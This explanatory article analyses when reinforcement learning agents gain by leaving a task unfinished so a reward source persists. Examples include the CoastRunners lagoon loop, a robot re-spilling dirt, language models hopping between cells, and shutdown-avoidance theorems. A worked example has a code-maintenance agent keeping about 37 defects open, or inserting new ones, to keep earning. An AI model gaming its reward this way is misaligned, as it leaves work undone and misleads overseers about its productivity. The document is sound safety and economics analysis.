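# Agents that preserve a reward source instead of completing the task

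## Reward, episodes and what it means to keep a reward source

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Designers often give reward along the way, because an agent that gets no signal until the end of a long task has little to learn from. But if the reward stops once the task is complete, an agent can sometimes collect more by leaving the task undone. Economists know this problem from workers paid by the hour, and a related one from owners of forests and mines, who have to decide how fast to use up the resource that provides their income.

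The best-known example in machine learning is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). OpenAI trained the agent on the video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect good racing. The agent found a lagoon off the main route where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

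### The boat in technical terms

The game's state at any moment consists of the boat's position and speed, the positions of the other boats, and the targets now standing. The agent chooses an action, such as turning left, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which here is the points scored in that step. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A reward source is a state of the world, or a stock of something, from which an agent can draw reward more than once. The lagoon is a reward source because its targets return.

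Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, and not just at the next reward. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, defines the return from time *t* as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time *t* and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts for 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps away for 0.84, so an agent with a single prize to collect does better to hurry. Murphy also reads the discount factor as a risk: the agent behaves as if, at every step, there were a chance of 1 − γ that everything would stop. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A boat with that discount factor would steer for the nearest targets, and a bonus for finishing the race a minute later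 would count for less than a trillionth of its face value. OpenAI did not state which discount factor it used.

An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until it reaches a terminal state or is truncated. A terminal state leads only back to itself and gives no reward. If the finish line is terminal, a boat that crosses it gives up all the points it could still have collected in the lagoon. Truncation stops the run from outside, typically at a time limit. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a paper on a standard software library for training environments, explains why programmers should distinguish terminal states from truncation. Many learning algorithms estimate the future reward from each state. That estimate is zero after a terminal state, but after truncation the algorithm should use its estimate for the last state reached, as though the run had continued.

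Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the episode terminates after the last lap, the agent can cross the line in a way that would make it crash a second later, because nothing after the finish affects its reward. If the episode is truncated there instead, the agent learns to drive as if the race would continue. By the same logic, a time limit treated as truncation doesn't push the boat in the lagoon towards the finish, because the boat learns as if the targets would keep reappearing.

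In a continuing task, the agent starts again after finishing, and the reward it earns later still counts. Suppose the game put the boat back at the start line after every finish and went on adding points to the same return. Finishing would then take some time away from circling, but the boat could go back to the lagoon afterward. OpenAI did not state which of these arrangements applied, so nobody can work out from its post how much reward the agent would have lost by finishing.

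That uncertainty matters for DeepMind's (2020) claim about the same boat, that the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles. DeepMind treats the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make learning easier. Shaping can change the optimal policy unless it is "potential-based", which means, roughly, that an agent gains no net shaping reward by looping back to the same state. The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI's numbers don't establish it. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, whereas OpenAI observed a learned policy, which is whatever training produces. Its score shows that circling beats an ordinary finish, but not whether another route through the targets would have scored higher still.

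### Three conditions for preservation

Preservation means keeping a reward source in being when the agent could complete the task and so end it. Completion means reaching the outcome the designer wanted. A case counts as preservation if all of the following hold:

1. The agent can complete the task.
2. Completion would end the flow of reward, or shrink it.
3. The agent holds back for that reason, or training on that reward has taught it to hold back.

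The first two conditions describe the agent's situation and are close to the definition of an instrumental goal in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Here the event is the survival of the reward source. The third condition is needed because an agent with this incentive may not act on it. It may finish the task anyway because it never discovered in training that delay brings more reward, or it may delay for unrelated reasons. The second half of the third condition covers agents with no foresight, since trial and error can teach a program to circle even if it has no representation of the finish line as a threat to its reward.

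When nobody can inspect an agent's reasons for delaying completion, experimenters can change the reward instead. They keep the task the same, let reward continue after completion, retrain the agent, and check whether it still delays.

The CoastRunners boat probably qualifies. It learned to circle in the lagoon because it earned points there, and it would have had to leave the lagoon to finish the race. The first condition is the least certain, because OpenAI reported no run in which the same agent, or a similar one trained on a different reward, completed the course.

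An imaginary cleaning robot that spills dirt in order to clean it up again is a clearer case. In a footnote to their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that a clever agent judged by the amount of dirt it cleans up would bring in a load of dirt each morning. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in a later edition describes a vacuum cleaner that cleans, dumps everything back on the floor and cleans again for the length of an eight-hour shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office robot that makes work for itself in the same way. Such a robot can leave the floor clean, but it spills dirt because a clean floor gives it no further reward.

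Although this robot cleans the floor several times a shift, it doesn't complete the task, because it dirties the floor again each time and the designer wanted a floor that stays clean. The dirt is a reward source whether the robot leaves it lying or puts it back. The remedy in *Intelligent Agents* is to award a point for each clean square at each time step. This removes the second condition, because the robot keeps earning reward once the floor is clean.

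An agent that is stuck in a loop through incompetence does not count, even if its behaviour looks just like the boat's. *Intelligent Agents* retells the standard animal example, the sphex wasp. The female drags a stung caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist has meanwhile moved it a few inches, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times if the entomologist keeps moving it. She gains nothing from the repetition, so the third condition fails. The first arguably fails too, because her fixed plan cannot get past the interference. A simple vacuum agent that moves forever between two clean squares because its program has no instruction to stop does not count either.

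A careful worker who checks everything twice is harder to classify. On hourly pay, the worker meets the first two conditions, because they could hand the job over now and would then stop earning. Whether they are preserving a reward source depends on why they check. Russell and Norvig point out that looking before crossing a road is rational because it improves the expected outcome, and a vacuum cleaner should likewise re-inspect squares that may have become dirty again. A worker who checks to catch mistakes is therefore not preserving a reward source. If the worker drops the third and fourth checks when the employer switches to a fixed fee, those checks probably did serve to prolong the hourly pay, although a fixed fee also gives the worker a reason to skimp. Many real cases are likely to involve both motives, and observing a single run from outside will seldom be enough to tell them apart.

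Tampering with the reward signal is a different fault. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and exclude gaming a reward function that the agent leaves intact. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small, grid-based test environments, including an example of tampering. An agent has to water tomatoes and earns reward for each plant that looks watered, but it can also put a bucket over its head, after which every plant looks watered. The second condition fails here because properly watering all the tomatoes would earn as much reward as wearing the bucket, so the agent does not keep the bucket on to avoid losing reward by completing the task.

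The two faults can still occur together. Amodei and colleagues mention a board-game player that interferes with the sensor counting its score. If the false points stopped when the game ended, the player would have a reason to prolong the game, and doing so would be preservation.

### Reward and intended performance in a smaller boat race

Leike and colleagues also built a small version of the CoastRunners problem. Each of their environments has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. In the boat race, the agent moves around a circular track. It gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 point every time step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Performance is the net distance travelled clockwise. An agent that repeatedly steps off an arrow tile and back on gains 3 points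 and loses 2 every two steps, for a total of about 50 per episode, and completing laps earns no more. Two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, learned to move back and forth like this, which gave them high reward but poor performance.

In this race, no finish line ends the reward, so an agent that drives laps keeps receiving it. The second condition therefore fails, and the dithering is not preservation. The race shows only the gap between reward and intended performance, which is present in every case of preservation but also occurs without it.

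Language models show the same gap. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the race as text, in episodes of 50 steps. After step 36 of one run, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, began hopping between two cells. A few steps later it noted the oscillation in its written reasoning but kept hopping. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, drove laps. Çağatan and Zhao interpret the hopping as exploitation of the reward. However, their prompts described neither the goal nor the reward structure, and GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 points of reward, compared with 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, so confusion explains the result about as well as exploitation does. When Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its objective was to complete laps, that model's hidden performance score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still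 well below the 48.42 that the Thinking model reached without being told.

Çağatan and Zhao's training runs are better evidence that reward can teach the loop. They took smaller Qwen2.5 models, which had scored near the floor, and trained them on the visible reward alone. The versions with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow tile, ending with about +22 in reward and a performance score near 0.

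Çağatan and Zhao attribute the outcome to a failure of exploration: the models find the loop at once and never try a lap. That may well be what happened, but wider exploration probably would not have fixed it. They list a maximum reward of about 50, which fits the original 100-step episodes. At +1 for every two steps, a 50-step episode can yield only about +25, and the model that drove nearly perfect laps collected 24.07. The loop and the lap earn almost the same reward, so a learner that had tried both would have had almost no reward difference to learn from.

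## When continuing pays more than finishing

Suppose an agent receives a reward *r* at every step while its task stays open, and a completion bonus *R* once, when it finishes. It can finish in a single step whenever it likes, and afterwards it receives nothing. If it finishes now, it gets *R*. If it waits one step and then finishes, it gets *r* now and *R* a step later, which counts for γ*R*. One more step of delay therefore pays when

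$$r + \gamma R > R, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad r > (1-\gamma)R.$$

The right-hand side is the cost of delay, the part of the bonus that one step of discounting takes away.

Nothing in this setting changes from one step to the next, so an agent that gains by waiting once gains by waiting again. If it never finishes, its rewards add up to $r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \cdots = r/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing the inequality by 1 − γ shows that this endless stream is worth more than *R* under exactly the same condition. An agent that waits *n* steps and then finishes has the return

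$$(1-\gamma^n)\,\frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n R,$$

which is a weighted average of the stream and the bonus. A longer delay shifts weight from the bonus to the stream, so the best plan is either to finish at once or never to finish.

If r = 1, R = 50 and γ = 0.99, each step of delay earns 1 and lowers the present value of the bonus by 0.50. The stream is worth 100, twice the bonus, so an agent that maximises its return keeps collecting the stream instead of finishing. The bonus would have to exceed 100 to make finishing worthwhile. With the original bonus, the two options break even at γ = 0.98, and at γ = 0.9 the stream is worth only 10, so the agent finishes immediately. Designers choose a high discount factor so that an agent will work towards distant goals, but this also makes a reward source more valuable.

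### Risks and deadlines

Suppose that after each step there is a 2 percent chance that an outside event ends the episode, and the agent loses both the bonus and all later reward. A reward one step away is then multiplied by 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, and the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9702), or about 33.6. That is less than 50, so the agent finishes at once. A risk of just over 1 percent per step would be enough to make finishing the better choice.

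In training, this works only if the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as the end of reward. An algorithm that handles truncation as Towers and colleagues recommend still assigns the stream a value of 100.

A risk to the reward source alone does not have this effect. Suppose the source has a 2 percent chance of drying up at each step, but the agent can still finish the task afterwards. Waiting one step and then finishing yields r + γR whether or not the source survives, so the risk drops out of the comparison. The best plan is to draw on the source until it fails and then collect the bonus, for an expected return of about 66.8. The risk cuts the gain from holding back from 50 to about 17, but finishing first is still the worse choice. (Sources that regrow or run down as the agent draws on them need their own treatment, because each draw changes what is left.)

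With a known deadline, the agent collects the ongoing reward and then finishes the task just in time. Say the episode lasts 100 steps and the agent knows which step it is on. Each step of delay increases its return until the last one, when waiting any longer would forfeit the bonus. The agent collects reward for 99 steps and finishes on the hundredth, for a return of about 81.5, compared with 50 for finishing at once and 63.4 for never finishing. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent completed the task would find nothing wrong. If completion takes several steps, or sometimes fails, the agent has to start on it earlier.

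### Growth against discounting

In these examples the bonus stays the same size. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) give a rule for a prize that changes over time. An agent should wait while the prize is growing faster than it is discounted, and collect it once the two rates match. They apply this rule to problems in biology, economics and machine learning.

They express impatience as a rate per unit of time. A discount rate δ multiplies the value of a reward by $e^{-\delta}$ over one step, so

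$$\gamma = e^{-\delta}, \qquad \delta = -\ln\gamma.$$

A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to δ ≈ 0.01005, and δ = 0.05 corresponds to γ ≈ 0.951. Rates are convenient because they add. The 2 percent risk of a cut-off contributes −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.0202, which raises the total discount rate from 0.01005 to about 0.030. Tannira and Bettencourt likewise treat mortality and other hazards as components of the discount rate.

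The rule follows from the value of collecting a prize $R(\tau)$ at time τ, which is $R(\tau)e^{-\delta\tau}$. The logarithm of this value rises at the prize's proportional growth rate minus δ, so waiting increases the value as long as that growth rate exceeds δ. In the paper's linear example, the prize starts at zero and grows by a fixed amount per unit of time. Its proportional growth rate is 1/τ, which falls as the prize gets larger, and the best time to collect is τ = 1/δ. At δ = 0.05, that is 20 steps. If the prize grows by 1 per step, collecting after 20 steps is worth 7.36 at the start, compared with 6.07 after 10 steps and 5.41 after 40. An agent that finds the prize at step 25 should take it immediately.

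A fixed completion bonus does not grow, so the agent's only reason to wait is the reward it earns in the meantime. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse the opposite case, in which a person dreads a future loss. If the loss has size *L* and dread lowers the person's utility by κ*L* per unit of time, the person should take the loss immediately whenever κ > δ. If a bonus *R* replaces the loss and a reward *r* per unit of time replaces the dread, the agent should delay completion whenever r > δR. This is the continuous-time form of r > (1 − γ)R. For R = 50 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.5025 in continuous time and 0.50 in discrete time.

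When the bonus grows and the agent also earns *r* per unit of time while it waits, the agent should wait as long as the bonus's growth per unit of time plus *r* exceeds δR. In the linear example with *r* = 1, the best time to collect moves from 20 steps to 40.

Tannira and Bettencourt also point out that slower reward growth has the same observable effect as faster discounting. An observer who knows only when an agent finished therefore cannot tell whether the agent was impatient or its reward was growing more slowly.

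### What comes after the ending

The comparison so far has assumed that nothing follows completion. In practice, training software usually resets the environment and starts another episode, and the program keeps earning reward. This doesn't change the comparison if the return for the old episode stops at its end, because rewards from the new episode don't count toward it.

If later reward does count, finishing can become the better choice. Suppose each completion leads to a new task that gives no reward for a while, then offers the same choice between collecting 1 per step and finishing for 50. If that choice comes 20 steps after each completion, an agent that always finishes immediately has a return of 50/(1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 275, compared with 100 for collecting from the first reward source forever. Finishing remains better if the next completion is at most 68 steps away. With a longer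 gap, the agent should keep collecting, even though the task is a continuing one.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a continuing task, adding a constant *c* to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so their ranking doesn't change. In a task that can end, it adds $c(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$, where *N* is the number of steps in the episode. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short ones.

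Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and 50 for completing the task, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Delaying completion by one step adds the −1 and loses another 0.50 to discounting, so the agent finishes as soon as it can. Adding 2 to every reward raises the step reward to 1 and the completion reward to 52. Each step of delay now gains 1 and loses 0.52, so the agent avoids finishing. Any added constant above about 1.52 has this effect, because the agent stops receiving the constant when the episode ends. If the agent kept receiving it at every step after completion, finishing would gain as much from the constant as waiting, and the agent would again finish as soon as it could.

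*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, tests this effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, and only this sign determines whether the agent should continue or end the episode.

Designers can introduce such a constant by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for passing as the expert. One common reward formula is always positive and another is always negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual implementations implicitly give the terminal state a reward of zero.

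In their example, an expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal, while another agent returns to the first state once before finishing. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the direct route has the higher return only if the first move earns less than about 2 percent of what the last move earns. With a fully trained discriminator, the first move would earn about 63 percent of what the last move earns, so the detour has the higher return. The calculation is the same as r > (1 − γ)R, with a two-step loop instead of a single step of waiting.

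Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived a similar condition for an agent that follows the expert almost to completion and then alternates between right and wrong moves. This loop earns more reward than finishing at any discount factor above about 0.62, far below the values in common use. They also trained agents using the negative formula with the discriminator's output fixed at one half, so the reward was a constant penalty that carried no information about the expert. The agents still learned to complete the task in the simpler environments. Good performance on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the expert.

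The constant can also be arbitrary when designers infer a reward function from people's preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a learned quantity that fits the preference data equally well no matter what constant is added to it. If an agent uses that quantity as its reward in tasks of varying length, the constant can determine whether ending the task earns more reward than continuing.

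Even in continuing tasks, where adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the shift can disrupt learning. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that standard methods perform much worse after such a shift, and that subtracting the average reward fixes the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), adding 100 to every reward led to catastrophic failure for almost every combination of task and algorithm. If an agent behaves differently after a shift, its incentives may have changed, or its training may have broken down.

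### Death and the sign of reward

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that an idealised agent can switch from avoiding its own death to seeking it when its rewards shift. They study AIXI, a mathematical model of a fully general learner that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected return. Under some of these hypotheses, the probabilities of all possible next observations sum to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no action. They prove that an agent maximising its return then behaves as if death were an inescapable state with a reward of zero, even though no one specified that value.

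The main results concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain and immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The proofs assume that the agent always has some action whose value is not zero. Death has a value of zero, so shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best. For a constant reward r, the comparison between continuing and death is the inequality r > (1 − γ)R with R = 0. A completion bonus moves the threshold away from zero, so the sign of the reward alone no longer determines whether continuing is worth more than finishing.

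AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from a biased record, because it only observes histories in which it survived. Each time it survives a risky step, the true hypothesis becomes less probable relative to an otherwise identical one in which the step is safe. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. The result requires the true environment to be computable and its safe counterpart to be among AIXI's hypotheses.

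The same bias could weaken the effect of the cut-off risk that made the agent with the bonus of 50 finish at once. Suppose that agent starts out believing that the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero. The stream is then worth about 67, the average of 33.6 and 100, which is more than the bonus, so the agent delays finishing. After 50 steps without a cut-off, the stream is worth about 82. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a related effect, in which the average discount rate falls as the delay gets longer if the hazard is uncertain.

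Interpreting missing probability as death is open to dispute. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. (Hutter also co-wrote the 2016 paper.) They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next and assigning it the value of the worst case. When the possible rewards include zero and are never negative, the worst case is zero reward from then on, and the two approaches agree. With negative rewards, the worst case is the most negative reward forever, so the missing probability is no longer attractive and the death-seeking result does not carry over. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify such pessimism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the death interpretation.

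The dispute matters little for ordinary episodic training, where the reward does stop at zero. Martin and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that agents people can actually build may behave differently from AIXI. They still tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, leading an agent to destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they add that such an agent would pose a safety risk of its own.

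### Counting reward functions that favour staying

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked more broadly how often it is optimal to avoid a terminal state across many possible reward functions. They assume that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite environment it observes completely. Each state has its own reward, and the agent keeps receiving a terminal state's reward at every later step, whereas in the examples above a terminal state gives no reward. So when the agent avoids a terminal state, the reason is not that its rewards would stop.

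Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of three states, one of which is terminal, and the rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step can be assigned to the states in any order. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which amounts to setting γ = 1, settles in the state with a reward of 3. Only two of the six possible orders give that reward to the terminal state, so in the other four the agent stays out of it. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for every way of redistributing a reward function's rewards among the states. At least as many of these arrangements make it optimal to end up somewhere other than a given resting state as make it optimal to end up in it. In Pac-Man, "game over" is one such state, and the player can reach thousands of alternatives by staying alive.

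This result on terminal states holds for average reward. A separate theorem covers every discount factor, but it requires exact symmetries in the environment that are hard to satisfy. The claim that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than picking one blindly. A designer who wants the task finished will deliberately attach a high reward to finishing it, so the terminal-state result is less informative about task completion than about shutdown, which the reward function may not cover at all.

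Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. The paper replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that either this makes the problem easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent will see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour.

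The objection also shows how this theorem differs from the comparison of *r* and *R*. Splitting a terminal state into a thousand states that all give no reward would not change whether r > (1 − γ)R holds. An agent preserves a reward source because of the reward the source gives, regardless of how many alternatives there are.

Thorstad's other main objection to the counting is that an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. If its values favour shutdown, we learn little about what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements would not. The count is informative only if training could easily have produced one of the other arrangements, and Turner and colleagues' model does not include training. Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown is different from setting out to disempower humanity, and that the theorems do not establish the latter.

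*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) criticises theorems of this kind for assuming that the agent maximises, or has learned to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards. This assumption limits how far the theorems apply to artificial agents in general, but it is less of a limitation here because an agent that earns reward step by step fits the description.

The assumption of optimality is harder to defend. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 sequel, drops this assumption and the requirement of full observability. It covers any decision process that can be steered towards different outcomes by changing the reward function. It still counts over possible targets, so Thorstad's objection still applies. Turner later argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that even very capable trained agents will not generally have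 reward as their goal.

The inequality r > (1 − γ)R describes the optimal policy, not the learned one. With a bonus of 50, a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent must continue for 69 steps before its accumulated discounted reward exceeds the bonus, and it may never continue that long during training.

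## Renewable reward sources and optimal harvesting

So far, the ongoing reward has stayed the same however often the agent collected it. In a fishery, though, each fish caught brings in money but leaves no offspring, so a larger catch now means smaller catches later. Economists have worked out how many fish a profit-seeking owner should leave in the water. Their calculation applies to any agent that earns reward by using up something that regrows.

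### The sole owner's rule

The standard model has a single owner and no competitors. The stock *x* grows by *F*(*x*) per unit of time and the owner harvests *h*, so the stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) - h.$$

Each harvested unit earns a reward of 1, and the owner wants the largest discounted total, $\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-\delta t}\,dt$.

Suppose the owner begins with a stock of $x_0$, immediately harvests it down to a lower level *x*, and from then on takes only what grows back. The return is

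$$(x_0 - x) + \frac{F(x)}{\delta}.$$

Leaving one more unit to grow costs a reward of 1 now. In exchange, the harvest rises by $F'(x)$ per period forever, which is worth $F'(x)/\delta$. The cost and the gain balance at the stock $x^*$ where

$$F'(x^*) = \delta.$$

The left-hand side is the return on the last unit left to grow. While that return is above the discount rate δ, the owner does better to leave the unit in the water, as a saver leaves money in an account that pays enough interest. Once the return drops below δ, the owner should harvest the unit.

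This argument compares only plans that hold the stock steady. To cover other plans, substitute $h = F(x) - dx/dt$ into the integral and integrate by parts, which turns the return into

$$x_0 + \int_0^\infty \bigl(F(x) - \delta x\bigr)\,e^{-\delta t}\,dt.$$

The term $\delta x$ is the interest the owner gives up by leaving the stock unharvested. If $F'$ falls steadily as the stock rises, $F(x) - \delta x$ is largest at $x^*$, so the owner should reach that level as fast as possible and stay there. An owner with more than $x^*$ harvests the surplus at once, and an owner with less harvests nothing until the stock grows to $x^*$.

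Tannira and Bettencourt's waiting rule would compare δ with the growth rate of the whole stock, $F(x)/x$, because their agent collects its prize only once. An owner who can keep harvesting compares δ only with the growth that the last unit of stock adds.

Fishery managers often aim instead for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace every period. It lies at the top of the growth curve, where $F'(x) = 0$. Diekert (2013) objects that this target leaves out economic criteria. Hatcher points out in *Renewable resource exploitation* that, in the simple model, only an owner with a discount rate of zero would choose it.

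### A worked example

The usual choice for *F* is logistic growth,

$$F(x) = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right).$$

Here *r* is a growth rate, not a reward. A small stock grows by a fraction of about *r* per period. Growth slows as the stock becomes crowded, and it stops at *K*, the carrying capacity. Take r = 0.2, K = 100 and δ = 0.05. Then

$$F'(x) = 0.2\left(1 - \frac{x}{50}\right) = 0.05,$$

which gives a kept stock of 37.5. That stock grows by about 4.69 units per period. Harvesting this growth forever is worth 4.6875/0.05 = 93.75, while liquidation, taking all 37.5 units at once, is worth only 37.5.

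The maximum sustainable yield comes from a stock of 50, which grows by 5 per period. An owner who keeps the stock at 50 and harvests the growth has a return of 100. An owner who harvests 12.5 units now and then keeps the stock at 37.5 gets 12.5 + 93.75 = 106.25. The later harvests are slightly smaller, but the immediate harvest more than makes up for the loss.

Suppose the owner also receives a completion bonus once the stock reaches zero. Liquidating a stock of 37.5 is then better if 37.5 plus the bonus exceeds 93.75, so the bonus must be above 56.25. The rule for a constant reward gives the same figure, since the yield exceeds the interest on 37.5 units by 2.8125 per period, and 2.8125/0.05 = 56.25.

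The threshold is the same for any larger starting stock, because the owner harvests the surplus under either plan. It is lower for a smaller stock, because the owner would first have to wait for the stock to grow. From 10 units, the wait is about 8.4 periods and the threshold is 51.5. Even an owner with a single unit would rather wait about 20 periods for the stock to reach 37.5, because waiting is worth 33.8 and harvesting the unit immediately is worth 1.

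Growth per unit of stock never exceeds *r*. If the discount rate δ is at or above 0.2, no unit grows fast enough to be worth keeping, and the owner liquidates even without a bonus. At lower discount rates, the owner keeps a stock of $x^* = \tfrac{K}{2}(1 - \delta/r)$, which rises as the owner becomes more patient.

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate δ | Kept stock | Yield per period | Bonus needed for liquidation |
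|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0.01 | 47.5 | 4.99 | 451.25 |
| 0.951 | 0.05 | 37.5 | 4.69 | 56.25 |
| 0.905 | 0.10 | 25.0 | 3.75 | 12.50 |
| 0.861 | 0.15 | 12.5 | 2.19 | 2.08 |
| 0.819 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | none |

A more patient agent preserves more of the stock, but patience has a much larger effect on the bonus needed to make the agent finish the task. When the discount rate falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the kept stock grows by about a quarter and the required bonus rises eightfold. In this model, the agent never keeps more than 50 units, however patient it is, but the required bonus has no upper limit.

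### A backlog of software defects

An agent that maintains a codebase might earn one point for each defect it fixes. Unfixed defects lead to new ones, because programmers build on faulty code and write workarounds that also fail. The stock is the backlog of unfixed defects, the harvest is the number of fixes per period, and completion is a backlog of zero. The growth rate is how fast the backlog would grow if it were small and the agent left it alone. The carrying capacity is the size at which the backlog would stop growing, perhaps because so little of the code works by then that nobody builds on it.

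With the example's illustrative numbers, the best plan is to keep 37 or 38 defects open and fix between four and five per period. The agent would look productive because it would close defects steadily and keep the backlog manageable. It could clear the backlog but wouldn't, because a clean codebase would leave it nothing to fix. If it took over a codebase with one known defect, it would leave that defect unfixed for about 20 periods.

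The agent shares several of the owner's circumstances. It earns the same reward for each defect it fixes, it discounts later rewards, and, if nobody else fixes defects, it alone decides how many remain. Fixing every defect also ends the flow of rewards, provided that only existing defects produce new ones.

That last assumption is doubtful, because new code adds defects even to a clean codebase. If one extra defect arrives per period regardless of backlog size, $F'$ doesn't change and the agent still keeps a backlog of 37.5 defects. But if the episode ends when the backlog reaches zero, an agent that completes the task also forfeits the reward from those extra defects, so the bonus has to exceed 76.25 instead of 56.25.

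The owner in the model can also harvest any amount instantly, whereas an agent needs time for each fix. If the agent can fix at most ten defects per period, clearing a backlog of 37.5 takes about 5.4 periods, during which another 16 or 17 defects appear. The bonus comes later and has to exceed about 60.8. An agent limited to four fixes per period can't clear the backlog, because 37.5 defects produce 4.69 new ones per period, so its unfinished work doesn't count as preservation.

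Risk affects this reward source differently from the constant one. Suppose there is a 5 percent risk per period that the team rewrites the whole module, which wipes out the backlog and gives the agent no reward. The agent could then lose every defect it has left open, so this risk adds to the discount rate and the stock it keeps falls from 37.5 to 25. With a known deadline, the agent clears the backlog just in time, as before.

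An agent that can write code as well as repair it can insert defects itself instead of waiting for them to multiply, like the cleaning robot that spills dirt. The harvesting model leaves out this option, so it probably underestimates how much reward such an agent could collect without finishing the task. The model also assumes that the owner fully knows the growth curve, which a trained agent would have to learn from experience.

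### When the owner takes everything

Fisheries economists usually treat extinction as the outcome to avoid, but the defect-fixing agent completes its task by eliminating the stock of defects. Wherever a profit-seeking owner would wipe out a species, a similar agent would therefore finish the task even without a bonus for finishing. Extinction is also the desired outcome of a bounty on pests.

Clark's classic paper, *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), showed that the best economic use of a renewable resource might be to drive it to zero, as Fraser, Roberts and Brock recount in *The economics of species extinction*. The finding doesn't depend on competition or short-sighted mistakes. In the linear case, where reward is proportional to the harvest, a sole owner whose discount rate exceeds the species' growth rate makes more by catching every animal and investing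 the proceeds. Fraser and colleagues also summarise later work in which Swanson described such a species as an inferior asset.

According to Sinn (1982), Clark and a co-author stressed that extinction is optimal only under further conditions. One important condition is that harvesting must still be profitable when the stock is almost gone. Some fish gather in schools and remain easy to catch even when few are left, but most animals become harder to find as their numbers fall. Fraser and colleagues report that many researchers therefore doubt that overharvesting alone is likely to cause extinction.

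Hatcher's general version of the rule includes this effect:

$$\delta = F'(x) + \frac{\pi_x}{\pi_h}.$$

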